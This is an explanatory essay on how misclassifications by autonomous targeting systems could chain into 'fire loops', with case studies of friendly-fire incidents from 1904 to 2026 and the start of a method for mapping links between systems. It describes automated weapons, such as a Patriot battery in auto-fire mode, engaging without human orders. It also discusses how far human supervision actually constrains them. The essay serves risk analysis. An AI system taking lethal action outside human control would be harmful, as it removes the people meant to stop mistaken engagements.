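# Fire loops between autonomous targeting systems: how one misclassification can set off a chain of engagements, and how to test for it and stop it

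## What a fire loop is and what connects one system's shot to the next

An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, selects and engages targets without a person approving each one. The most common examples are guns and missile batteries that defend a ship or a base against rockets and missiles arriving too fast for a crew to deal with one at a time. In *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (Defense One, April 2015), Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted at least 30 countries with defences that can fire under human supervision but without human approval.

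A fire loop could arise where several such weapons operate within range of one another's sensors. One of them fires at something it has misclassified, such as a friendly aircraft that its software has labeled an enemy missile. The shot changes what a second system detects, the second system fires, and the effects of its shot reach the first. "Fire loop" is a descriptive label, not a term of military doctrine. There is no known documented case of a fully automated fire loop, but the parts that would form one exist.

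### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one decision to fire at one target, however many rounds or missiles it uses. A targeting system consists of sensors, software and fire control, in one machine or in several that exchange data. It works in six steps. A sensor detects something that stands out from the background. Software joins successive detections into a track, an estimate of one object's position and heading. A classifier assigns the track to a class, such as aircraft, missile or bird, using speed, height, radar reflection and the reply, if any, from the "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment that friendly aircraft and ships carry. Rules then determine whether an object of that class, in that place, at the current state of alert, is a permitted target. If it is, the weapon fires. Finally, the system assesses whether the target went down and whether it needs another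 shot.

In the American counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system (C-RAM), for example, machine and crew share these steps. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a radar network that finds and tracks incoming rounds, and software that draws a "do not engage" sector around friendly aircraft. A soldier confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button, and the machine does the aiming and firing.

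A misclassification happens at the third step, but its cause often lies earlier. For example, interference can produce a track where there is no object, and the classifier will still assign that track a class. Classifiers that learn from examples can also be wrong with high confidence. Scharre cites an experiment in which neural networks identified animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence, in images that look like static to humans. A rule permitting fire only above some confidence score would have let those errors through.

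Later steps are poor at catching a misclassification. The system applies its firing rules to the assigned class without checking it again. Assessment then establishes whether the shot destroyed the target, not whether the target was the right one. Scharre notes, for example, that a Patriot air defence battery lacks the sensors to establish that an aircraft it has hit was friendly. The system may well log such a hit as a success, although US Department of Defense policy would call it an unintended engagement, which means force used against people or objects that the operators did not intend to attack.

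### How far a person is involved

Scharre separates three degrees of human control. With a human "in the loop", the machine does everything up to the decision to fire, then waits for a person to authorise each engagement. With a human "on the loop", or supervised autonomy, it fires by itself unless a person intervenes. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can observe the weapon and correct it in time, often because there is no communication link. "Loop" in these phrases means the decision cycle of a single weapon, not a fire loop.

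Two existing weapons that home on radar emissions show how much human control matters when something goes wrong. A crew launches the HARM missile at a particular radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can circle for more than two and a half hours and dive on whatever radar it finds, without anyone choosing the specific target. If both had the same faulty seeker, the Harpy would have far more time and space to find a wrong target.

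In practice the degrees overlap. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, UNIDIR (2023), stresses that autonomy is not binary. A supervised weapon that loses its radio link becomes unsupervised if its designers programmed it to carry on. Approval can also provide little real control, as in 2003, when the crew of an American Patriot battery authorised a shot at a British aircraft that the system had labelled a missile. Even so, requiring approval for each shot puts a person between every shot and the next, which supervision does not. Scharre compares that person to a circuit breaker, because one failure then cannot lead to many unless somebody agrees each time.

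### A loop between two systems

In an invented example, two air defence systems, A and B, guard neighbouring bases of the same army, both under supervised autonomy. A friendly drone returns with broken IFF equipment, and system A's classifier identifies it as a cruise missile. System A fires an interceptor and hits the drone.

After A's first mistaken engagement, B's sensors register a fast object that rose from the direction of A, an explosion, and falling fragments, some of them heading toward B. B's classifier identifies one fragment as an incoming rocket, and B fires. Its interceptor crosses the area that A's radar covers, and A classifies it as a second missile and fires again. This is now a fire loop, a chain of engagements in which each shot helps cause later ones and the effects return to systems that have already fired. If B's interceptor had flown in another direction, there would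 have been two mistaken engagements but no loop.

Neither system has broken down. Each applies its rules to the data from its sensors, and an inspector who tested either system alone against real missiles and rockets might find little wrong. The supervisors are also in a difficult position, because each sees a screen on which the system seems to be fending off an attack.

### What can serve as a link

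A link is any path by which one system's action changes what another system detects, classifies or is permitted to do. The example above used physical traces, the most obvious kind of link. Firing puts new objects into the air (the missile, then debris), and an explosion produces light, heat and noise. A system under attack may release decoys designed to resemble real targets to a sensor. It may also switch on a tracking radar, and other equipment can pick up the radar's emissions and treat them as a sign of attack. These traces affect the second system at the detection step, and only if it is close enough to sense them.

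Shared track data can pass a misclassification to a system that has not sensed the object itself. Modern air defences often pool their tracks so that one unit can engage what only another can see. If A has labelled a track as hostile, B may receive that label with the track. Pooling can also make an error look better supported than it is. If two units report the same object and the network does not detect that both reports come from one radar, the track will wrongly appear to be independently confirmed.

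A shot can also raise the state of alert, which changes the firing rules without adding information about any particular object. As a made-up example, suppose that in quiet conditions a system may engage only tracks that its classifier scores at 0.9 or higher for "missile", and that the threshold drops to 0.7 after a first engagement nearby. The system may now fire on tracks scoring between 0.7 and 0.9, which it would have left alone a minute earlier. The higher alert can outlast the debris by hours and can reach units that did not detect the first shot.

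The opponent's return fire can also connect one shot to the next. The second system detects a real attack, classifies it correctly and shoots back, and the first system, now really under fire, does the same. Only the first shot requires a misclassification, so better classifiers would not end the exchange that follows. There are signs of interest in automating this kind of reply outside conventional weapons. Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 UNIDIR paper on autonomous weapons and cyber operations, recounts Edward Snowden's unconfirmed allegation that a US National Security Agency programme called MonsterMind could come to include an automatic counterstrike against the source of a piece of malware.

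### Repeated errors and common-mode failures

Many mistaken shots in a short time are not necessarily a fire loop, and the simplest alternative is that one system is repeating its own error. If its classifier mistakes a certain type of friendly aircraft for a missile, it will do so each time one flies past. In the worst case, Scharre writes, an autonomous weapon could keep engaging wrong targets until its magazine is empty. No other system is involved, so switching off the faulty one stops the mistaken shots.

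In a common-mode failure, one cause makes several systems fire wrongly at about the same time, so it is harder to tell apart from a loop. Scharre's example from outside the military is the Fukushima nuclear plant, which lost grid power after an earthquake in 2011, before the resulting tsunami flooded 12 of its 13 backup generators. In weapons, the likely common cause is software, since every copy of a system carries the same flaw. Human crews have some protection because thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way.

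In a fire loop, the other systems would not have fired without the first shot, whereas in a common-mode failure they would have fired anyway because the flaw was already in them. An investigator who has only the times of the shots may not be able to tell which occurred, and would also need to know what each system's sensors were detecting when it fired.

The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. Vignard points out that using the same code in many systems copies any vulnerability into all of them, which is a reason to use different systems. But systems from different suppliers, with algorithms built for different purposes, may interact in unforeseen ways, so they need common standards. If an army buys three different air defence systems to avoid a shared flaw, someone has to examine how each of the three pairs interacts. The two failures can also combine. If A and B run the same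 classifier, and it tends to mistake debris for rockets, a shot by either system is likely to set off the other.

### Positive feedback and tight coupling

A fire loop would grow through positive feedback, in which the result of a process feeds back into it and strengthens it. A thermostat uses negative feedback, since warmth switches the heating off. Vignard's example of positive feedback is a pair of online booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other until a biology textbook that normally cost less than $40 was on offer for more than $23 million. Both programs were doing what their owners had told them to do. If one program always sets its price at *a* times the rival's, and the rival's program sets its price at *b* times the first's, each full round multiplies the price by *ab*. The price rises if *ab* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. With illustrative values of *a*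 = 0.99 and *b* = 1.25, the factor is about 1.24, and the price goes from $40 to $23 million in about sixty rounds. With the same *a* and *b* = 1, the price would drift gently down.

For weapons, the counterpart of that product is the reproduction number, R, the average number of further mistaken engagements that one mistaken engagement causes. A chain dies out if R is below 1 and can grow if R is above 1. Unlike prices, which have no ceiling, a fire loop ends even if nobody intervenes, because launchers run empty, though it may use a good deal of ammunition first.

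Whether anyone can intervene depends largely on what the sociologist Charles Perrow called coupling. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. By complex, he meant that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items" (Perrow, quoted in UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, 2016).

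The standard case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Automatic safety devices responded, but somebody had left one valve closed, and another stuck open. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, whose control room had some 2,000 alarms, found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes. Each fault was minor on its own, but they combined too quickly for the operators to cope.

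Air defences that stand close together and share data are both complex and tightly coupled. A human approval step adds slack, but extra equipment may remove it. UNIDIR reports that redundancy, the backup parts engineers add for safety, has caused accidents by multiplying hidden interactions. A data network that lets one battery fire using another's radar data is this kind of backup, and it also links the two batteries. UNIDIR also reprints a comparison by the political scientist Scott Sagan that shows an organisational difficulty. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to deal with surprises, which is hard to combine with the central control that tight coupling requires.

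Perrow's theory does not predict how often accidents will happen, which is a serious gap for anyone who must decide whether to switch on a particular set of systems. An accident that is "inevitable over a long enough time" could happen next month or in ten thousand years, so hardly any record of safe operation could count against the theory. Scharre, who relies on it, accepts that designers often cannot predict the rate of such accidents in advance. There is also evidence that rates vary a great deal with how people run the technology, as the rival school of "high reliability" theory maintains. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme, SUBSAFE, and lost only one in the following forty years, a submarine without SUBSAFE certification, although submarines did not become noticeably simpler over that period.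 Scharre doubts that many armed forces could copy the programme for autonomous weapons, and UNIDIR doubts that a careful culture among operators helps much with machines that act largely out of their sight. Both doubts are reasonable, but neither helps to estimate a rate. The theory is most useful for finding where accidents could start, and judging how likely they are requires a separate estimate for the systems in question.

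### Where the idea of a "flash war" comes from

The worry about weapons reacting to each other came from finance. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, trading programs helped drive the Dow Jones index down by nearly 10% in minutes. Scharre cited the crash in a Defense One article of April 2015 and suggested that many malfunctioning autonomous weapons could likewise spiral out of control, potentially into a "flash war". It is unclear whether Scharre was the first to use the phrase, which has come to mean fighting that automated systems start or escalate faster than people can control it.

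The longer study of February 2016 added a reason to expect worse from armies than from traders. Competitors do not show each other their algorithms, so neither side can predict how the two will interact, and war has no equivalent of the regulator who can halt trading. On 11 April, UNIDIR held a meeting in Geneva on types of risk from autonomous weapons. The invitation, UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), noted that legal and ethical risks had received nearly all the attention so far. Scharre spoke there on flash war. Borrie (2016), in *Unintentional risks*, gave a working definition of such risks as those that arise if autonomous weapons do not behave as their designers and operators intended, and asked whether anyone had systematically mapped them. UNIDIR's safety paper of the same year lists inadvertent interactions, with "flash war" in brackets,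 among the possible causes of failure.

Earlier accounts mostly involved two enemies, or one side's weapons all malfunctioning. In a 2017 paper, Vignard wrote that besides a "flash conflict" between opponents, there could be a "friendly fire" flash incident, in which different systems in one military's arsenal set each other off. Of these cases, this is the closest to a fire loop within one force. Scharre brought the wider argument to general readers in his 2018 book *Army of None*.

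Vignard also holds that the effects of such interactions are by definition unpredictable, which seems too strong. Anyone who had both booksellers' formulas could have predicted the $23 million textbook with simple arithmetic. Nobody foresaw it because nobody had looked at the two formulas together. A military can at least try to do this when it owns both systems, but not when one belongs to an opponent. These authors argue by analogy from markets and industrial accidents, and none reports a case of autonomous weapons provoking one another.

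### Autonomous weapons in use in 2026

Reports from the war in Ukraine now describe weapons that choose their own targets, outside the narrow defensive role that Scharre considered in 2015. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone came down towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a building beside it and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation published in August. It says that operators had sent the drone to that station, and that Ukrainian officers and experts concluded that onboard software picked the exact point to strike on arrival, probably the propane tanks.

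The strike and the deaths are certain, but the degree of autonomy is inferred from wreckage. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish account of the investigation, gives the fullest version of the reasoning. The Times's reporters saw two drones from earlier attacks that had failed to explode. Each contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to image recognition, and Nvidia confirmed that the device they had photographed was its product. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia does not sell it in Russia but that resellers do. The drones had no antennas for remote control, but this is weak evidence of autonomy because a drone can also fly a preprogrammed route. The stronger evidence is an unencrypted module from which Ukrainian specialists read stored images of terrain and code. They judged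 that the code showed training to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks.

Accounts differ on whether investigators also found such a computer in the drone that killed the three people. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, a Greek report, places one in the debris at the station, while the devices that Rzeczpospolita describes came from other drones. Rzeczpospolita quotes Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington as saying that, if the findings hold, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Ruberry's headline uses the phrase "fully autonomous", which goes further than the evidence, because people chose the station. According to the Ukrainian account, the drone was unsupervised only in its last phase. There is also no sign of a misclassification, as the drone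 seems to have headed for the kind of object its makers had trained its software to attack.

Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told The Times of London that Ukraine had also tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea in recent months. He said it attacked fuel stores and military vehicles and killed no civilians, according to the Ukrainian outlet Censor.net in *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*. This is one politician's account of his own side's weapon. As reported, neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian case involved a weapon reacting to another weapon's shot.

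## What past incidents show about chains of mistaken fire

Chains of mistaken fire are much older than autonomous weapons. Gun crews have fired at friendly forces, fishermen and empty sky, partly because others nearby were already shooting or had reported an attack. The record for automated weapons is shorter and consists of two accidents with ships' guns and three incidents involving Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003. Together, these cases include most of the steps a fire loop would need, but no single case includes them all, and none shows two automated systems triggering each other's fire.

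### Gun crews without automation, 1904 to 1943

On the night of 21 October 1904 a Russian fleet was crossing the North Sea on its way to fight Japan. Its officers half expected Japanese torpedo boats even there. At about 8 p.m. the repair ship Kamchatka, which had fallen behind, fired on a Swedish merchant ship and other passing vessels, and reported by wireless that torpedo boats were attacking it from all sides. Admiral Rozhestvensky warned his ships to keep a sharper watch. Shortly before 1 a.m. his battleships came upon British trawlers on the Dogger Bank, saw a green flare, which was an ordinary fishing signal, and opened fire.

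An international commission of inquiry met in Paris that winter and found that the firing lasted ten to twelve minutes. It killed two fishermen, wounded six and sank one trawler. Russian shells also hit the Russian cruiser Aurora, whose chaplain later died. A majority of the commissioners concluded that there had been no torpedo boats and that nothing justified opening fire. They reported that the admiral gave the general signal to cease fire after another of his cruisers, the Dmitrii Donskoi, signalled its identity.

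The Kamchatka made the first error about five hours earlier. Its wireless report reached crews who had seen none of the supposed attackers, and made them readier to mistake a trawler for a warship. The firing could be stopped only because, that night, a ship in danger could identify itself and the admiral could reach all his gunners with one signal.

The firing over Los Angeles on the night of 24–25 February 1942 comes closer to a loop. A Japanese submarine had shelled the Californian coast the evening before, and American radar picked up something unidentified at sea. Reports of aircraft followed. At 3:06 a.m. observers saw a balloon with a red flare over Santa Monica, four anti-aircraft batteries fired, and others across the city joined in. They fired more than 1,400 shells in about an hour. Witnesses reported between one and several hundred aircraft. No bombs fell, the gunners shot nothing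 down, and Japan said after the war that it had sent no aircraft. The damage came from falling shell fragments and traffic accidents in the blacked-out streets.

The Army Air Forces' official historians thought that much of the confusion probably came from shell bursts, which observers mistook for aircraft when searchlights caught them. If so, this was a fire loop made up of people, in which each salvo produced more apparent aircraft for every battery in view, including the one that had just fired. Without a record of what each crew was aiming at, this explanation remains only probable. Unlike the Dmitrii Donskoi, no target here could identify itself, and the shooting gradually stopped a little after 4 a.m.

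Off Sicily on 11 July 1943, gunners fired on real aircraft that were friendly. German aircraft had been bombing the American beaches and ships all day. Late that evening, 144 American transport aircraft arrived with paratroopers, flying low and slowly. The leading group dropped its men without trouble. Then, according to the US Army's official history of the campaign, a single machine gun fired on the aircraft behind, and within minutes guns on shore and on the ships were firing too. They shot down 23 aircraft and badly damaged 37. Among the paratroopers, 229 were killed, wounded or missing.

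Commanders foresaw the danger and sent warnings to the anti-aircraft units. General Patton, who thought the gunners were jumpy, tried to cancel the flight at about 8 p.m. but could not get through by radio. Once the firing began, it continued until the aircraft were out of range.

The gunfire itself seems to have passed the misidentification from one gunner to another here. A gunner who sees tracer rising toward a dark shape learns that someone else has judged it hostile, but has no time to ask why. Twenty guns firing at one aircraft look like twenty independent judgements when there may have been only one. Tracks pooled over a data network can create the same false agreement.

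### Two accidents with automatic ships' guns

The Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that protects a warship against missiles at short range. In its automatic mode it operates under supervised autonomy.

On 10 October 1989, off the American east coast, the amphibious ship USS El Paso fired its Phalanx gun at a target drone in a live-fire exercise. The gun hit the drone, then engaged it again as the wreck fell toward the sea. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of another ship, USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and wounding a petty officer.

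The first engagement was correct, but the system then mistook the falling wreckage for a continuing threat, so the gun was reacting to the result of its own shot. This is the smallest case that could count as a fire loop, and it could hardly have lasted long because the wreckage was about to hit the water. A second Phalanx within radar range might also have detected the wreckage.

The other accident did involve two ships. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq launched Silkworm anti-ship missiles at a group that included the battleship USS Missouri, and a British destroyer, HMS Gloucester, shot one down. The Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal-coated fibres that gives a radar a false target. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, two or three miles away, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four of its rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died.

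This is the clearest recorded case of one unit's action setting off an automated weapon on another. The Missouri launched decoys, as a ship under missile attack should. The decoys changed what the Jarrett's radar detected, and the Jarrett's gun fired at a target no person had chosen. The chain ended there because the Missouri did not shoot back. If the Missouri had carried a weapon that automatically returned fire, nothing about the Jarrett's mistake would have stopped that weapon from firing.

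The usual accounts of both accidents are brief and don't explain what made each gun stop. They are good evidence that wreckage and decoys can set off an automatic gun, but they can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The American Patriot is a ground-based system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. It could, however, defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success. Over the same weeks, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft,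 and a friendly aircraft attacked a Patriot battery.

In the first of the three incidents, on 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. The software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's IFF query got no reply, and the crew approved the shot because they believed the missile was heading for them. A British military inquiry found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were much broader than the threat in Iraq required, and that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed. The battery was also still waiting for part of its communications equipment, so the crew had few ways to check what they were seeing.

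According to SpaceNews, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 two days later, and the F-16's pilot took the radar for part of an Iraqi missile system and fired at it. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* also describes the attack as a response to the Patriot's mistaken tracking. The board's summary lists no deaths in this incident.

Of the three incidents, this one came closest to a loop. The battery tracked a friendly F-16, the battery's radar emissions looked like an attack, and the F-16 fired on it. The F-16 used an anti-radiation missile, which Patriot was allowed to shoot at in self-defence. If the battery had detected the missile in time, it could have classified it correctly and fired at it under its rules, without a further mistake. There is no report that it did, and none of these accounts explains why not. The chain included a human pilot and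 went no further than the radar that had started it.

The third incident killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, during a battle south of Baghdad. Scharre reconstructed it in *Army of None*. A Patriot battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile, a false track that he traces to interference between the radars of neighbouring Patriot batteries. The battery's launchers were on standby, a setting in which they cannot fire. Its battalion headquarters ordered it to bring them to ready, so that the crew could act if the missile proved real. But the software was still in auto-fire mode, in which it engages any track that meets its criteria for a ballistic missile unless an operator intervenes. Once the launchers were ready, the system launched two interceptors without anyone giving an order to fire, and they hit the F/A-18.

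In the board's public summary, unlike in Scharre's account, the aircraft itself was classified as an attacking ballistic missile, which would make this an ordinary misclassification of a real object. If Scharre's version is right, one system caused another's error, because a friendly radar created a target on another's screen merely by operating nearby. A commander could reduce that risk by spacing the batteries or assigning frequencies. If the board's wording is exact, the fix would have to be in the classifier. The complete report is classified, and the board conceded that it often had too little data to determine exact causes. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) notes that an Army briefing that summer did not state the causes explicitly either.

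By Scharre's account, the standby setting was a weak safeguard because it kept the launchers from firing after the decision to fire had already been delegated to the machine. An officer who said "ready" may have meant "prepare", but making the launchers ready removed the last obstacle to automatic fire.

Patriot's error rate looks much smaller per sortie than per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of major combat, so two shootdowns come to roughly one in 20,000. An officer quoted in Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value* made a similar argument in 2003, claiming "99.8 percent success" over the 15,800 sorties flown over Iraq by mid-April, although two errors in 15,800 is nearer 99.99%. But Patriot fired on very few of those flights. It carried out 11 engagements, against nine Iraqi missiles and two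 friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five was a mistake. The rate per engagement is the relevant one for deciding whether to believe that a Patriot has just fired at an enemy.

The board estimated that with about 60 batteries (up to 40 American and 22 allied) and so many flights, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, enough for even a very rare failure to cause a death. MIT Technology Review thought the board was suggesting that the coalition had deployed too many batteries because its intelligence on Iraq's forces was faulty.

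Three shortfalls stand out in the board's summary. First, the IFF system, Mode IV, had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that the problem had never been properly fixed. The Pentagon had spent $3 billion since 1991 on improving Patriot against ballistic missiles, according to a congressional study cited by Government Executive. Second, air defence systems did not share a common picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software. That suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

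The board asked for more control by operators, safe corridors for returning aircraft and a better shared picture. It expected much from MEADS, the planned successor to Patriot, which was to have close connections to other air defence systems. Better connections would have helped the Tornado's crew, since a neighbouring unit might have recognised the aircraft, but they would also have let a misclassification spread to more units. The 2003 incidents are evidence of the danger of isolated batteries. They do not test whether closer connections would spread mistaken fire, because the batteries were too poorly connected for one battery's false track to start others firing.

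Each of the three incidents was a single engagement, or a single attack by a pilot, with no run of shots that somebody had to break off. They happened days apart. All three involved the same weak identification equipment and the same procedures, so they were repeated failures from shared causes rather than a chain.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly aircraft within about a minute while escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to hit Navy ships or aircraft there more than 200 times since October 2023. The Navy's inquiry is the most detailed of any recent case, though the Navy blacked out many conclusions in the 152-page report it released. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the findings.

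Link 16, the data network that ships and fighters use to share tracks, went down at about 6 p.m., hours before the first shot, and came back just after 9 p.m. The IFF equipment had been failing for weeks. Houthi forces reacted to American strikes sooner than expected, and commanders switched aircraft from strike missions to defense against drones and missiles, which surprised the captain of the cruiser Gettysburg. Some radio messages went unacknowledged as the aircraft returned. The ship's watchstanders came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed, but two F/A-18 Super Hornets were still in the air, labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

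Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December (22 December local time), the cruiser Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two Super Hornets. The first jet's crew was watching the ship and assumed it was shooting at a drone until the missile turned toward them. They ejected and survived. The second crew saw the explosion, accelerated and manoeuvred, and the other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them before exploding in the water. The cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

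A lawyer on the strike group's staff was the first person there to notice that something was badly wrong, when he saw friendly symbols on what others had identified as an anti-ship cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch still did not order a hold or a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

No such order can have ended the shooting, because both missiles had been launched by 11:26. The published account does not make clear why the cruiser didn't fire a third missile at the third jet. Someone aboard may have had doubts, the track may have changed, or the chance to fire may have passed. If the Gettysburg had kept firing at the pace of that first minute, it could have launched several more missiles during the delay.

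The second shot appears to have been the same ship repeating its error, rather than a result of the first shot. Both jets carried the same wrong label for the same reasons, and the published findings give no indication that the hit on one made the other look more hostile. No other ship fired, although the lawyer's observation suggests that the false identification was visible beyond the Gettysburg.

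The findings concern people more than software. The investigators wrote that the captain had lost his grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, no "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. The Gettysburg and the carrier had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. The incident is therefore good evidence about the people who would supervise an automated weapon, though weak evidence about what the weapon itself would have done. The watch showed automation bias, or over-reliance on machines, when they trusted a network and an IFF system that they had reason to distrust.

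### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

At about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war between the United States and Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command announced the same day that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). It did not say whether the shots came from the ground or from the air.

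Press reports soon pointed to a crewed fighter. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report in which an unnamed American official said that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles. A second official said this happened shortly after several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the case said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory, and a former fighter pilot said that the survival of all six crew members suggested a small heat-seeking missile from behind. Specialists who later studied images concluded that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026).

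These accounts agree, but most rest on anonymous officials or on inference. There is still no public finding on the cause. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026, updated 5 October) lists the three aircraft as destroyed by friendly fire but gives no further explanation.

If the reports are right, a person made the same mistake three times in a short period, and no automated weapon selected the targets. The former pilot found this hard to understand, because the normal procedure is to query the other aircraft's IFF and go and look if there is no friendly reply. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous, since an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. Their heightened alert therefore plausibly contributed to the mistakes, though it was caused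 by an enemy attack rather than an earlier mistaken shot.

In June, Iranian state television broadcast an interview with three men, their faces hidden, who claimed to have flown two old F-5 fighters against an American camp in Kuwait. According to Janes, they claimed that the confusion they caused led to the shootdown. Nobody has confirmed this, and the timing is doubtful because they dated their raid to the second day of the war.

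We also don't know why the shooting stopped. With three missiles fired and three aircraft lost, the pilot may have already fired at everything in view, or he may have realised his mistake after the third.

### People and machines compared

People also produce runs of mistaken fire, and have done so on a larger scale than any automated weapon so far. Neither the Phalanx nor Patriot has caused anything like the losses off Sicily. But the comparison is uneven, because armies have had human gunners for centuries and automated weapons for only a few decades, mostly in small numbers and with people watching. The known incidents are also disasters that somebody thought worth investigating. Nobody has counted the times one gunner fired by mistake and the others didn't, so these incidents cannot be used to estimate a reproduction number for people or for machines.

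These incidents do weaken one argument for keeping people in charge of each shot, Scharre's point that human variety protects an army against mass failure. The argument is good when each person judges alone. But at Los Angeles and off Sicily the gunners could see one another's fire, and hundreds of people reached much the same wrong conclusion within minutes. Variety helps less when people take each other's shots as evidence of an enemy.

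Still, the human chains included people who could act on information the rules didn't cover. A Russian admiral understood what a cruiser's signal meant for the rest of his targets. The Missouri's crew did not fire back after taking four hits from an ally. A weapon can do the same only if its designers anticipated the situation. People can fail at this too, as the silence after the Super Hornet crew's radio call shows.

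The larger difference is how much can go wrong before anybody reacts. Scharre calls this a weapon's damage potential. It depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach and how long people take to correct it. At Los Angeles the gunners took about an hour to fire 1,400 shells. A Phalanx of the Jarrett's period fired about 3,000 rounds a minute, so it could fire that many in half a minute if its magazine were large enough. Its rounds are much smaller, but a supervisor would have to notice the error within seconds.

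The table separates cases where a person decided to fire from cases where a weapon fired automatically. "None" means that no incident in this section shows the link.

| Link | A person decided to fire | A weapon fired automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Shell bursts taken for aircraft | Probable: Los Angeles, 1942 | None |
| Falling wreckage taken for a threat | None | Observed, within one gun: El Paso, 1989 |
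| Another unit's decoys taken for a threat | None | Observed: Jarrett, 1991 |
| A friendly radar's emissions taken for an enemy's | Observed: F-16 and Patriot, 2003 | None |
| Interference between friendly radars creating a false track | None | Reported by Scharre, but the official summary differs: F/A-18, 2003 |
| A false report raising the alert in other units | Observed: Dogger Bank, 1904 | None |
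| A neighbour's fire taken as a sign that the target is hostile | Probable: Sicily, 1943 | None |
| A wrong label passing through a data network and causing a second unit to fire | None | None |
| One unit's interceptor taken for an incoming missile | None | None |
| Return fire after a mistaken hit | None | None |
| Effects returning to the first shooter, which fires again | Probable: Los Angeles, 1942 | Observed, within one gun: El Paso, 1989 |
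| Two automated systems setting each other off repeatedly | Not applicable | None |

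## How to find possible loops and estimate whether an error will spread

A reproduction number cannot be calculated from past incidents, so anyone deciding whether to switch on a particular set of systems has to work it out from the systems themselves. This starts with a list and a drawing, followed by arithmetic. The list and drawing are more reliable than the arithmetic, and sometimes they are enough. If no path leads from any system's shot back to a system that has already fired, the set cannot produce a fire loop, whatever the probabilities.

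### List the systems and what each one produces

The list should contain everything within sensor or weapon range of anything else on it, including equipment that belongs to another service or an ally. It should also contain unarmed equipment, because one weapon can affect another through a surveillance radar or a command post. People who can fire belong on the list too. In 2003, an F-16 pilot was part of a chain that began with a Patriot radar.

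For each entry, the analyst records what it can detect, what data and orders it receives, and what each of its actions produces. These actions must include more than firing. According to Scharre, friendly radars produced the false track that led to an F/A-18 pilot's death just by being switched on.

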